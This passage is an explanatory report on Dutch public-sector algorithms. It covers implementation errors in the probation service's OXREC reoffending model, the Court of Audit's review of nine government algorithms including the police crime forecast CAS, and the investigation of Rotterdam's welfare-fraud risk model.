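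Fazel, Chang and colleagues built the model from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners (*The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, 2016). On a separate group of Swedish prisoners, it had an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending within two years. Before adopting OXREC, the probation service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues tested it on 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 offenders on probation, and found an AUC of 0.68 for the prisoners (*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, 2019). The inspectors compare this with 0.75, the Swedish figure for one year. Compared with the two-year figure of 0.76, the drop is slightly larger than they report.

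An AUC of 0.68 is weak but not unusual. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.71 for the same tool. The developers point out that rival tools have often scored between 0.55 and 0.67 in everyday use.

Calibration was a bigger problem. The Swedish formula overstated Dutch risks, because 44% of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years, against 59% of the Swedish ones. The developers kept the Swedish weights but fitted new constants, one set for prisoners and another for people who had not been in prison. This corrected the average predicted risks, but it could not make the model much better at separating people who would reoffend from those who would not. Of the prisoners with a recalibrated general risk above 50%, 60% reoffended, so four in ten "high" scores were false positives.

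### Comparing the code with the published model

The probation service built the new formulas into its own case system. The inspectors compared the code of that system with the published formulas and found three implementation errors:

- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been detained, and the other formula for prisoners.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
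- In the general score, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512, where the published model has 0.571.

The version history, the code and the functional design (the document that describes what the software should do) showed that all three errors dated from 2018.

The effect of the swap is easy to work out from the formulas that Fazel and colleagues published. If $x$ is the sum of a person's weights, the risk of any reoffending within two years is

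$$1 - 0.4450^{\exp(0.8604\,(x - 0.0392))}$$

for someone who has been detained and

$$1 - 0.5612^{\exp(0.7741\,(x - 0.0392))}$$

for someone who has not. The numbers 0.4450 and 0.5612 are the shares of people who would stay out of trouble for two years if the inner bracket were zero. A higher $x$ makes the exponent larger and that share smaller. The 0.0392 is the same for everyone and makes up for a variable that the Dutch version leaves out.

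Suppose two people's weights each add up to zero, and one of them has spent a year in prison. The correct risk is 54% (high) for the former prisoner and 43% (medium) for the other person. The swapped formulas gave the former prisoner 43% (medium) and the other person 54% (high). If their weights had each added up to −2, the formulas would have given 13% and 11%, which are both low, so the swap would not have changed either person's band.

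The same calculation shows whose band the swap changed, if nothing else was wrong:

| Person | Correct risk | Correct band | Band after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | 24–30% | Low | Medium |
| Not detained | 39–50% | Medium | High |
| Detained for six months or more | 30–38% | Medium | Low |
| Detained for six months or more | 50–63% | High | Medium |

People detained for less than six months are missing from the table because two errors cancelled out. The software wrongly classed them as not detained, but it also swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, so they got the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

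The faulty drug weight mattered much less. In the example above, it would lower a drug user's general risk by about two percentage points. The swap also distorted the violent score less, because the two formulas give closer results. When the weights add up to zero, they give 22% and 18%, both medium.

### What the 21% means

To estimate the overall effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it.

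| Band from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the band was wrong in about 21% of cases. The software's underestimates of this risk were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, and its overestimates by 6.2 points. Some errors were larger than 15 points.

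But a "case" here is a combination of inputs, not a person. In describing their method in Appendix B, the inspectors mention no weighting by how often each combination occurs, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. The share of people who got the wrong band could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The inspectors concluded that the correct score would usually have been higher, but long detentions are as common as short ones in a list of all combinations, and much rarer among real offenders. In the Dutch validation study, only about 13% of people had been detained for six months or more, the group whose risk the swap understated. About 41% had not been in prison, and the swap overstated the risk for this group. For the 45% detained for less than six months, the errors cancelled out. If the probation service's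 caseload is roughly similar, about three times as many people had their risk overstated as understated.

Fazel and colleagues also noted that very few non-prisoners had a correct risk above 50%. So most of the non-detained people whom the software labelled "high" for general reoffending probably belonged in the medium band. This is a rough inference, since the data are from 2011–12 and the service now also uses OXREC for suspects who have not been convicted.

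Part of the 21% comes not from programming errors but from two variables that the Dutch version deliberately leaves out, migration background and severe mental illness. The developers' original model included both, and the inspectors put them back for the "intended" calculation.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), puts the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. That figure does not appear in the investigation report and is most likely 21% rounded up. The press release also applies it to actual recommendations, which the inspectors had not examined.

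### Why the validation study could not catch the errors

For the 2019 validation study, researchers ran the model's formulas on old records in their own statistics program. They found that the formulas predicted reoffending moderately well. They did not test the probation service's software, so they could not establish that the service would later copy the formulas correctly.

A separate check would have been easy. Someone could have invented a few people, calculated their risks from the published formulas, and compared the results with the case system's scores for the same people. A single case like the one above would have exposed the swap. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors.

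The government also confused the model with the software. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), written questions and answers from the lower house of parliament, an MP asked how much insight the probation service had into OXREC's source code. The minister, Dekker, replied that the service had insight into the algorithm because the developers had worked openly and made their articles public. That was true of the model, but the software had already been wrong for two years.

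Other weaknesses were visible in the published research. Eleven of the thirteen inputs were defined differently in the Netherlands and Sweden. In the Swedish data, for instance, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. Because the weights depend on the definitions, the developers could have re-estimated the weights on Dutch data, and the service could have had this done later with the data it had collected since 2018, but neither did.

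The developers and the inspectors also disagree about the missing variables. The Dutch version treats everyone as free of severe mental illness. Fazel and colleagues argue that such an omission shifts everybody's score by the same amount, and that refitting the constants corrects for it. This is right for the group as a whole, but officers use the score for one person at a time. The inspectors object that someone with psychosis gets the same score as an otherwise identical person without it, although the original model would give the person with psychosis a higher score.

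The inspectors found no coding errors in the three lists for sex offences, but only one, STATIC-99R, had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995–2002. STATIC-99R's "high" band starts at a 19.6% risk of another sex offence, while OXREC's starts at a 50% risk of general reoffending. For STATIC-99R, officers see the band and the points for each question but no percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same in both.

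### The warning about neighbourhood and income

The probation service had left migration background out of OXREC because Dutch law forbids treating people differently by ethnicity. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity, a concern that also applied to Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. The service answered that ethnicity was not one of OXREC's inputs, and Dekker told parliament that the neighbourhood score reflected social and economic status. Neither reply answers the objection, because a variable can measure poverty and still be correlated with ethnicity.

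The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had never compared OXREC with and without them. In reply to Van Dijck, it had argued that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0–2% on average. The inspectors reasoned that a variable with so little effect can hardly improve the model much. They concluded that the law prohibits using OXREC in its current form.

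The inspectors found that a justification was missing, but did not measure whether people with a migration background got scores that were too high. The formulas give some reason to check. In the Swedish data, immigrants reoffended slightly less than otherwise similar people, so the original model lowers their scores. The Dutch version instead gives everyone the same small reduction. In the example of the two people above, this makes the risk for someone with a migration background two to three points higher than under the full model. It is not known whether the Swedish pattern holds in the Netherlands.

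The service had also not carried out the privacy assessments that the GDPR requires for all four risk tools. It had one for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms.

### How officers used the score

According to the probation service, OXREC only supports an officer's judgement. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons, but the inspectors found that the software and training made this less likely. The software showed the result immediately before officers entered their own conclusion. A training podcast told officers that their judgement alone was about as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that officers who disagreed with the risk band could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the next band, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The general score had an average error of five to six points, so a difference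 that small meant very little.

Officers' final judgements matched OXREC's band in 78% of cases. This is only weak evidence that they followed it, since a careful officer and a reasonably good model would often agree anyway, and nobody recorded what officers thought before they saw the score. Stronger evidence comes from two other sources. In a 2021 study cited by the inspectors, Van den Berg and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most, though they did not consider OXREC decisive. And some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that they gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, or that it could settle a doubtful case.

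Human review did not reveal the errors in seven years, and it probably could not have, because nobody can tell from one file that a risk of 43% should have been 54%. Officers saw a percentage but not the weights behind it, and they often never learn whether a person reoffends.

### The pause and the government's reply

The inspectors warned the heads of the three probation organisations in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its findings. The inspectors thought it logical to suspend OXREC if the service could not fix all the errors quickly, but acknowledged that they had not studied how suspension would affect its work. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the junior justice minister, Van Bruggen, defended the delay by saying that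 so many officers needed new working arrangements first. Officers now give their own structured judgement, which a colleague may check.

Van Bruggen's predecessor, Rutte, had set out the government's position in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Rutte wrote that the probation service would act on all the recommendations, had commissioned a privacy assessment and would verify all the software before using OXREC again. According to Rutte, the service had already corrected some errors, including the swap, but he did not say whether it had corrected the six-month rule. If it had not, the software started in the autumn to use the wrong formula for people with short detentions, after years of using the right one by accident.

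Both state secretaries regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether these had changed the advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. They are probably right about the advice, but the service may still be able to recalculate the scores. The inspectors thought it could have retrained the model on the data it had collected since 2018, which suggests that it still has the inputs. If so, it could count how many people were put in the wrong band and whether that band was too high or too low, though neither state secretary proposed this.

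Without such a count, MPs could learn little about the effects of the errors. Struijs asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of them, and got no number. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another MP asked whether there were known cases of people who had wrongly received a heavier sentence. Van Bruggen said no, but nobody has recalculated the scores, so there could be unknown cases. Van Bruggen also said the service would remove neighbourhood and income only if they were found to cause unjustified discrimination, and agreed that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic.

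### Whether OXREC counts as AI

The inspectors consider OXREC a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act. Because OXREC was already in use, most of the requirements, such as logging, technical documentation and human oversight, would apply to it from August 2030. The probation service argued that OXREC was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the inspectors on that point in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*. Under the Act, an AI system may adapt after its introduction but does not have to, and most machine-learning systems in use don't. They find it harder to say whether OXREC "infers" how to produce its output, which a system must do to count as AI under the Act. The inspectors think it does, because a computer derived the weights from data on people whose later criminal record was known. They think the three sex-offence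 lists fall outside the Act, because people devised the scoring rules.

The argument against calling OXREC AI is that it uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers choose the variables and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network can learn combinations from the data. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that some spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and that computer scientists routinely call them machine learning. If OXREC is AI, so are many ordinary statistical tools, including some that estimate credit risk or the risk of heart disease, though not all of them would count as high-risk.

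The EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The inspectors think the ban doesn't cover OXREC because an officer makes the final assessment. That argument becomes weaker the more often officers simply adopt the score.

The head of the Dutch data protection authority, which would supervise high-risk systems under a draft Dutch law, also described OXREC as AI in March 2026. The probation service is still examining whether the Act applies. It plans to resume using OXREC once it has made the improvements, and Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

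## Nine Dutch government algorithms tested against one set of requirements

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) ("Algorithms tested"), published by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) on 18 May 2022, tested nine algorithms from nine government bodies against the same requirements. Three of the nine met them. The audit was broader but shallower than the inspection that found the errors in OXREC nearly four years later, which looked closely at a few algorithms in one service. The Dutch audit describes the systems as they were in early 2022, and the police have since abandoned their algorithm.

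### How the Court chose and scored the algorithms

The auditors started from the list they had compiled for their first study of algorithms and added candidates from press reports, the national ombudsman and the research organisation TNO. They looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought government bodies were most likely to be using badly. They also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques. They included only algorithms in current use, leaving out pilots and systems that had been switched off. Because the auditors deliberately picked risky cases, the Court warns against treating six out of nine as a failure rate for the Dutch government.

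The auditors then applied the framework from their 2021 audit. Each government body had to explain how it limited each risk in the framework and supply documents as proof. At least two auditors rated each measure as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the body could respond and send more evidence before the rating became final. An ineffective measure meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another safeguard lowered it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of twelve key elements, such as monitoring, bias in the data or access rights.

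The verdict is therefore strict, but it doesn't show how serious a body's problems are. A body fails whether its only weakness is its IT controls or it has problems almost everywhere, and the Court's summary chart uses the same colour for medium and high risks.

| Body | What the algorithm does | How far it decides alone | Main requirements it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Advises an official | Agreements with the supplier, bias checks, privacy assessment, IT controls |
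| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Estimates the risk of error or misuse in applications for Covid business support | Approves low-risk applications | IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Applies the rules for housing benefit | Approves applications that meet every condition | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Applies the rules for state pensions | Approves applications that meet every condition | IT controls |
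| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Informs police teams | Bias checks, privacy assessment, limits on data collection, IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier records of a foreign national | Informs officials | Agreements with the supplier, bias checks, IT controls |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Judges medical fitness to drive | Can declare a driver fit | None |
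| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Supplies data for the fine | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Compares files to check social assistance payments | Sends signals to municipalities | None |

Four of the nine algorithms could approve an application without an official's involvement, but a person had to look at any application before it was rejected. Only the photograph checker and the crime forecast were technically complex. The rest were decision trees, data exchanges, a search function and a fairly simple risk model.

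### Photo-checking software that its owner could not check

When someone applies for a Dutch passport, an official looks at the photograph. Software then checks whether the head is centred and fills enough of the frame, and whether the eyes are level. The official makes the decision and can overrule the software.

The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and maintenance of this software, and its contract with the supplier had no clear terms about the algorithm. The Court concluded that the office could not see how the algorithm worked. The office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. It would not have known if the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

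In Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the office replied that the software analyses features of the photograph and not of the person, that an official always makes the final decision, and that nobody had complained. It had also carried out a privacy assessment after the audit, and its procedures now barred the supplier from changing the algorithm without the office's knowledge.

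So the office would at least know when the software changed, but its reply contains no test of whether some groups' photographs fail more often. The software works partly from contrasts between pixels, so it could well be less reliable for dark skin even if nobody designed it to consider skin colour. The lack of complaints is weak evidence against this, since someone with a rejected photograph will probably just have another taken.

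A direct test would not be difficult. The office could run a varied set of acceptable photographs through the software and count the rejections in each group. It also has useful records of cases where an official accepted a photograph that the software advised against. The photograph and the official's reason stay on file for 16 years, according to the government's written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

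The Directorate-General for Migration had outsourced its search algorithm and also had no recorded agreements on responsibility. The software compares a person's details with existing records and returns a percentage match, which helps the police and immigration services avoid registering the same person twice. The state secretary questioned how such a simple search could be biased. It could be biased if it works less well for names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet. The state secretary accepted that the ministry was still responsible for the risks after outsourcing, and promised an impact analysis.

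### Crime forecasts without a bias check

The police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to decide where to send officers. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms, CAS divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted the recent incidents of a certain type of crime in or around it, and the known suspects living nearby, over a 12-week period. It then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, to calculate how likely another such incident was. Police teams saw the riskiest squares and times on a map.

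The Court worried that past policing shapes the records. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 100 drug deals in 12 weeks, and the police normally discover 10% of them. If they patrol one district more heavily and discover 20% there, their records show 20 deals in that district and 10 in the other. Police using a forecast based on these records would send more officers to the first district and find more deals there, even though the same number of deals take place in both.

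The police answered that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, which limits this effect. That is a good answer for burglary, because victims usually call the police wherever they live. It is less convincing for drug dealing, which CAS also forecast, because there is no obvious victim to report it. The count of known suspects also depends partly on whom the police have investigated before.

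The Court found that the police had not checked CAS for bias, so it could not rule bias out, but none of this shows that CAS was biased. A good check would have needed some measure of crime that doesn't depend on police activity, such as a survey of victims.

The Court may have been too lenient in listing the police among six bodies whose algorithms used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or characteristics derived from it. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*, a justice minister's reply to parliament, Van Weel (2026) disclosed that CAS had used neighbourhood statistics on income, household composition and social status until the end of 2022. The inspectors later criticised two variables in OXREC, income and neighbourhood, as likely proxies for ethnicity. Unlike OXREC, CAS rated places rather than people, but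 extra patrols still affect the people who live there.

The Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the CAS code in 2021 and called it clear and easy to follow, but gave no opinion on the weaknesses that the Court later raised. Readable code makes it easier to check for bias, but the check is still necessary because the possible bias is in the data.

The police disputed most of the verdict. They argued that CAS made no decisions about individuals, so it was low-risk and needed no privacy assessment. They also objected that the Court had applied the GDPR, when a separate law governs police data. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), two MPs asked what difference applying that law would have made, and the minister replied that nobody could predict this. The objection matters for the privacy findings, but the missing bias check would be a weakness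 under either law.

The minister also pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective, and said the police had taken most of the others but not documented them well enough. The framework has more than 50 questions, so the gaps were considerable even by this account.

### Why it matters who has access

None of the six failing bodies knew whether access to the algorithm and its data, or the right to change the algorithm, was limited to the staff who needed it. Weak IT controls of this kind were the main reason the Enterprise Agency, the Benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank failed.

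This finding affects how far anyone can rely on the others, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the Benefits department shows in March that its software calculates housing benefit correctly. If an unknown number of people can then edit the rules, and nobody logs the edits, the result may no longer hold in June. Nobody could work out afterwards which decisions a bad edit had affected, either. With OXREC, a version history helped the inspectors date the errors.

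The Social Insurance Bank objected that the Court's framework was meant mainly for self-learning algorithms, while its own software applied simple pension rules. This is not a strong objection, because someone with access can alter a simple rule at least as easily as a learned model. The Court also took its IT requirements from general security standards that cover ordinary computer systems.

The Benefits department made the better argument that proper controls on its whole computing environment automatically protected the algorithm inside it. General controls can do this, but the Court replied to arguments of this sort that they are too often the only controls in place, and that algorithms need specific protection against changes to their rules and manipulation of their data.

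In October 2022 the government told parliament that it had received no reports of incidents caused by poor IT controls around algorithms, but a government body that does not know who can access its system would have difficulty noticing an incident.

### What the three passing systems had in common

The three systems that passed were all simple. The Central Judicial Collection Agency looks up a licence plate in the vehicle register to get the owner's name and address. The Benefits Intelligence Agency compares files, for example to find people who receive social assistance from two municipalities for more than 30 days. The driver-testing office uses a decision tree that follows the legal rules on medical fitness.

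Four other simple algorithms failed, so simplicity alone was not enough to pass. The bodies that passed also had access, changes and back-ups under control. The collection agency, which depends on another body for its data, had a written agreement on the quality of that service and regularly monitored performance. The driver-testing software passed even though it can declare someone fit to drive without a person making the decision.

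A pass meant that the body had taken measures against the risks in the framework, not that the algorithm's outputs were correct. When MPs asked how often the Benefits Intelligence Agency's signals were correct, the government said it had no figures on this, on whether municipalities followed the signals up, or on what came of them. The driver-testing office had somewhat better evidence, because it periodically checked a sample of its software's decisions and reported no faults.

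The same limitation is clearer in the Enterprise Agency's risk model. According to the agency, the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) rated all its measures on model and data as fully effective. But the Court also notes that nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it was unclear whether the agency had approved and rejected the right applications.

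The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what officials showed them. They saw the models and could explain in outline how the models worked, but they do not report recalculating any results. This method would probably not have uncovered the swapped formulas in OXREC.

### The cost of switching a system off

The Court also argued that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks. It gave the example of a 2019 pilot in which the Social Insurance Bank showed municipalities where people might be misusing personal budgets, which they use to buy their own care. The results looked promising, according to the Court, but the health minister stopped the pilot because using it nationally would have required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government had not decided whether to change the law. In the meantime, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse. The Court's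 English summary describes the pilot as an algorithm that the bank took out of use, which makes it sound more established than it was.

The Court's other example is a model that the Benefits department used from 2013 to July 2020 to select the riskiest applications for manual checks. The department stopped using it because it did not comply with the GDPR, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Without the model, the department needed more people to check applications. The extra staff cost money, but the government was not entitled to save that money by breaking the law. The Court did not estimate how much fraud or error went unnoticed as a result in either case.

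According to the government, the Enterprise Agency received 722,000 applications and requests for final settlement, decided 49% of them within a week and 96% within eight weeks, and paid out more than €8 billion. The government said that matching this without the agency's model would have required over 400 extra specialised staff in the busiest weeks, or about 252,000 hours of work in total. This is the agency's own account, and it compares the model only with doing the same checks by hand. A simpler model might have saved much of the same time.

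Such drawbacks strongly influenced the response to the audit. The state secretary for digitisation, Van Huffelen, asked the ministries to have their IT and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms that failed the audit could stay in use while they were being fixed, and all six did. The National Office for Identity Data argued that stopping its algorithm could cause trouble at borders for travellers with poor photographs. The Directorate-General for Migration argued that without its algorithm, officials would create more duplicate or incorrect records. These arguments are reasonable, but they came from the organisations that ran the systems and from their ministries.

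### The end of the police system

The Netherlands Court of Audit praised Van Huffelen's quick response but called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying. It urged the responsible minister to make them address the risks. The justice minister disagreed that the police had been reluctant and said they were looking into further measures on every point.

The published follow-up on the other failing systems consists mostly of promises made in 2022. The National Office for Identity Data planned to finish its improvements, including a register of its algorithms, within six months. The migration directorate expected its outsourced IT to meet the government's security standard by the end of 2022. The Enterprise Agency's model belonged to a temporary Covid scheme.

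The police carried out a human rights impact assessment of CAS, which the Algorithm Register listed by June 2024, when the system was still in use. They phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, just over ten years after its introduction and three and a half years after the audit. The register recorded this in December, but it attracted little attention until the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped the system. The article prompted the questions in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026).

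Van Weel replied that CAS had helped some police teams, but its exact operational value was unclear. The criteria the police had set for it no longer met current standards, and fixing the shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth. Van Weel added that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination, though Amnesty International had warned that CAS could reinforce existing prejudice. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) say more bluntly in *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the police forecast crime for years without proof that the system worked.

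It is hard to say how much the audit contributed. Van Weel does not mention the audit and credits an internal quality process that the police had begun to strengthen about a year and a half earlier. The police are now putting their other high-risk algorithms through the same process, with the older ones following in stages. They have many to review. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the police used 23 AI systems, more than any other organisation it counted.

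## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the police had not checked their crime forecasts for bias, but it could not say whether the forecasts were biased. Rotterdam's audit office had reached much the same conclusion in April 2021 about a model that the city used to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. Two years later, journalists obtained the model, ran it and measured how it scored different groups. Both inquiries followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly suspected thousands of people of fraud.

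### How the model chose people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine-learning model that it had first built with the consulting firm Accenture. *Methodology*, an account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports of how it analysed the model, describes the version from 2020 and 2021, which used 315 inputs per person. Some were facts such as age, gender and neighbourhood. Around 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the inputs also covered the length of someone's last relationship and whether they played sports.

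The model was a "gradient boosting machine" made of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number. The training software built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model added up the trees' numbers and rescaled the total to give a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and typically re-examined the 1,000 to 1,500 people at the top. It also selected people at random and by theme.

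The city and its critics disagree about what a re-examination was. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a written answer to the city council, the city executive called it a periodic conversation with an income adviser, not a fraud investigation, and said most of the irregularities it revealed were mistakes. Lighthouse Reports found that some people only had to show documents such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee's advice on the case, accepts that the procedure was formally not a fraud investigation but notes that an invitation could still feel like an accusation.

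### Training on past investigations

The model learned from data on people the city had already investigated. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the development team's account, explains that the model predicted "irregularity" rather than deliberate fraud, because the data often could not prove intent. A past case counted as irregular if the city had reclaimed money or had changed or ended the benefit.

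The first attempts went wrong. In one early model, living outside Rotterdam, for instance in Suriname, predicted irregularities. The city would never have granted these people benefits if it had known their addresses. Investigators had discovered the addresses and corrected the records, so the model was using the results of the investigations it was meant to predict. The team then wrote a script to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation began.

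This did not solve a deeper problem. The city had started nearly all its past investigations because of a signal, such as a tip from a member of the public. About half the people in the training data had an irregularity, while earlier random samples had found one in only 10–25% of recipients. An invented example shows how such a selection can distort a model. Suppose two districts are identical, but the city has chosen whom to investigate in different ways:

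| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients with an irregularity | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| How the city chose whom to investigate | At random | From tips |
| Investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Irregularities found | 20 (20%) | 50 (50%) |

A model trained on these 200 files would rate people in district B as much riskier. If it uses no other information, the next 100 invitations all go to B, where investigators find about 20 irregularities, no more than a random draw would. With those results added, B's rate in the training data falls to 70 out of 200, or 35%. A year later it is 90 out of 300, or 30%. The estimate keeps improving but stays above A's 20%, so the city never checks anyone in A again. Random checks in both districts would expose the mistake.

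Rotterdam carried out random checks and added some of the results to the training data. But the large round under way in 2018 covered only the south of the city and was finding irregularities in just 16% of cases. Mixing those cases with tip-based cases from elsewhere could have made people in the south look lower-risk than they were. Lighthouse Reports could not see how the city had selected each person, so nobody outside the city knows which groups the mixture helped or harmed.

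The development team had noticed signs of a feedback loop. In a 2017 pilot, every person in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 41% of all recipients. A single report was enough to put someone in those records, and for 88% of the group an earlier check had found nothing. The team warned that these people would find it hard to escape suspicion, that other groups would go unnoticed and that the model could reinforce itself. It suggested a separate model for people with no record. It also asked whether people who had a lot of contact with the city cheated more or were only more likely to be caught.

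### The city's own test

The pilot was the main evidence for adopting the model, and it was well designed in one respect. Investigators re-examined 151 of the thousand people with the highest scores and 101 people chosen at random, without knowing which group each person was in. They ended the benefit or reclaimed money in 40% of the high-scoring cases and 31% of the random ones.

The evidence that the model worked was mixed, though Gemeente Rotterdam concluded that it did. If the model were useless, a difference in hits at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. A difference as large as the one in benefits ended, 22% against 9%, would be much less likely. But investigators found nothing to correct for six in ten of the people the model had ranked highest. The team also noticed that high scorers were more likely than others to be leaving welfare for work or study anyway.

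The pilot did not test whether the model treated groups fairly. The issue had not come up in the privacy assessment for the earlier laboratory phase either. In that assessment, the team answered that the project did not use data about vulnerable groups, although everyone in the data was on welfare. It also answered that the profiles could not lead to exclusion or stigma. At that stage nobody was acting on the scores, and the team promised a new assessment for each later phase.

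### What the auditors found

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) is the city's audit office. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") examined the city's use of algorithms in general, with the welfare model as an example. The audit's criteria were responsibility, transparency and fairness.

The city had no complete register of its algorithms and nobody with final responsibility for them. Developers and users did not consult each other enough. The city had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they did better than older methods. It did compare the welfare model with older methods in 2017, but it retrained the model every year, so one test of an early version is weak evidence of how later versions performed.

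The auditors could not trace what choices the city had made on ethical questions about the welfare model. People invited to a re-examination could not find out what part the algorithm had played. The auditors also found that the model could produce biased outcomes, for example because it used low literacy as an input, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this.

Low literacy is a proxy for ethnicity, because people who struggle with written Dutch are more likely to have a migration background. The link is imperfect because some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly, as the city pointed out. Still, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

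Deleting the variable might not have removed its effect, because a model can reconstruct much of a missing variable from related inputs. Lighthouse Reports later found that other inputs, such as records of meetings with the city, revealed whether someone had passed the Dutch language requirement. Caseworkers also tended to give people who hadn't passed it more pessimistic estimates of how soon they would find a job.

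The city executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. But days after the audit came out, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten wrote to the council calling for an end to risk profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). In July the city produced a governance plan that provided for an algorithm expert and an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). It also published a first register that included the welfare model. According to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the city maintained that it did check variables for discrimination and concluded from the audit that it should record those checks better. The audit office later re-examined the city's algorithms at the council's request, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes its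 second verdict as considerably milder.

### What the journalists measured

Lighthouse Reports, which worked with WIRED magazine, had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. It also gave them the list of variables, its own evaluations and, when court action looked possible, the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The file containing the charts also included the real data, without names or postcodes, which the city said should not have happened. The journalists kept the data for their analysis because they judged that keeping it was in the public interest.

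They made two kinds of comparison, counting a score in the top tenth as a flag. The simpler one asks whether two groups are equally likely to be flagged. If $d=1$ means that the model flags someone and $G$ is the group, the condition is

$$P(d=1 \mid G=1) = P(d=1 \mid G=0)$$

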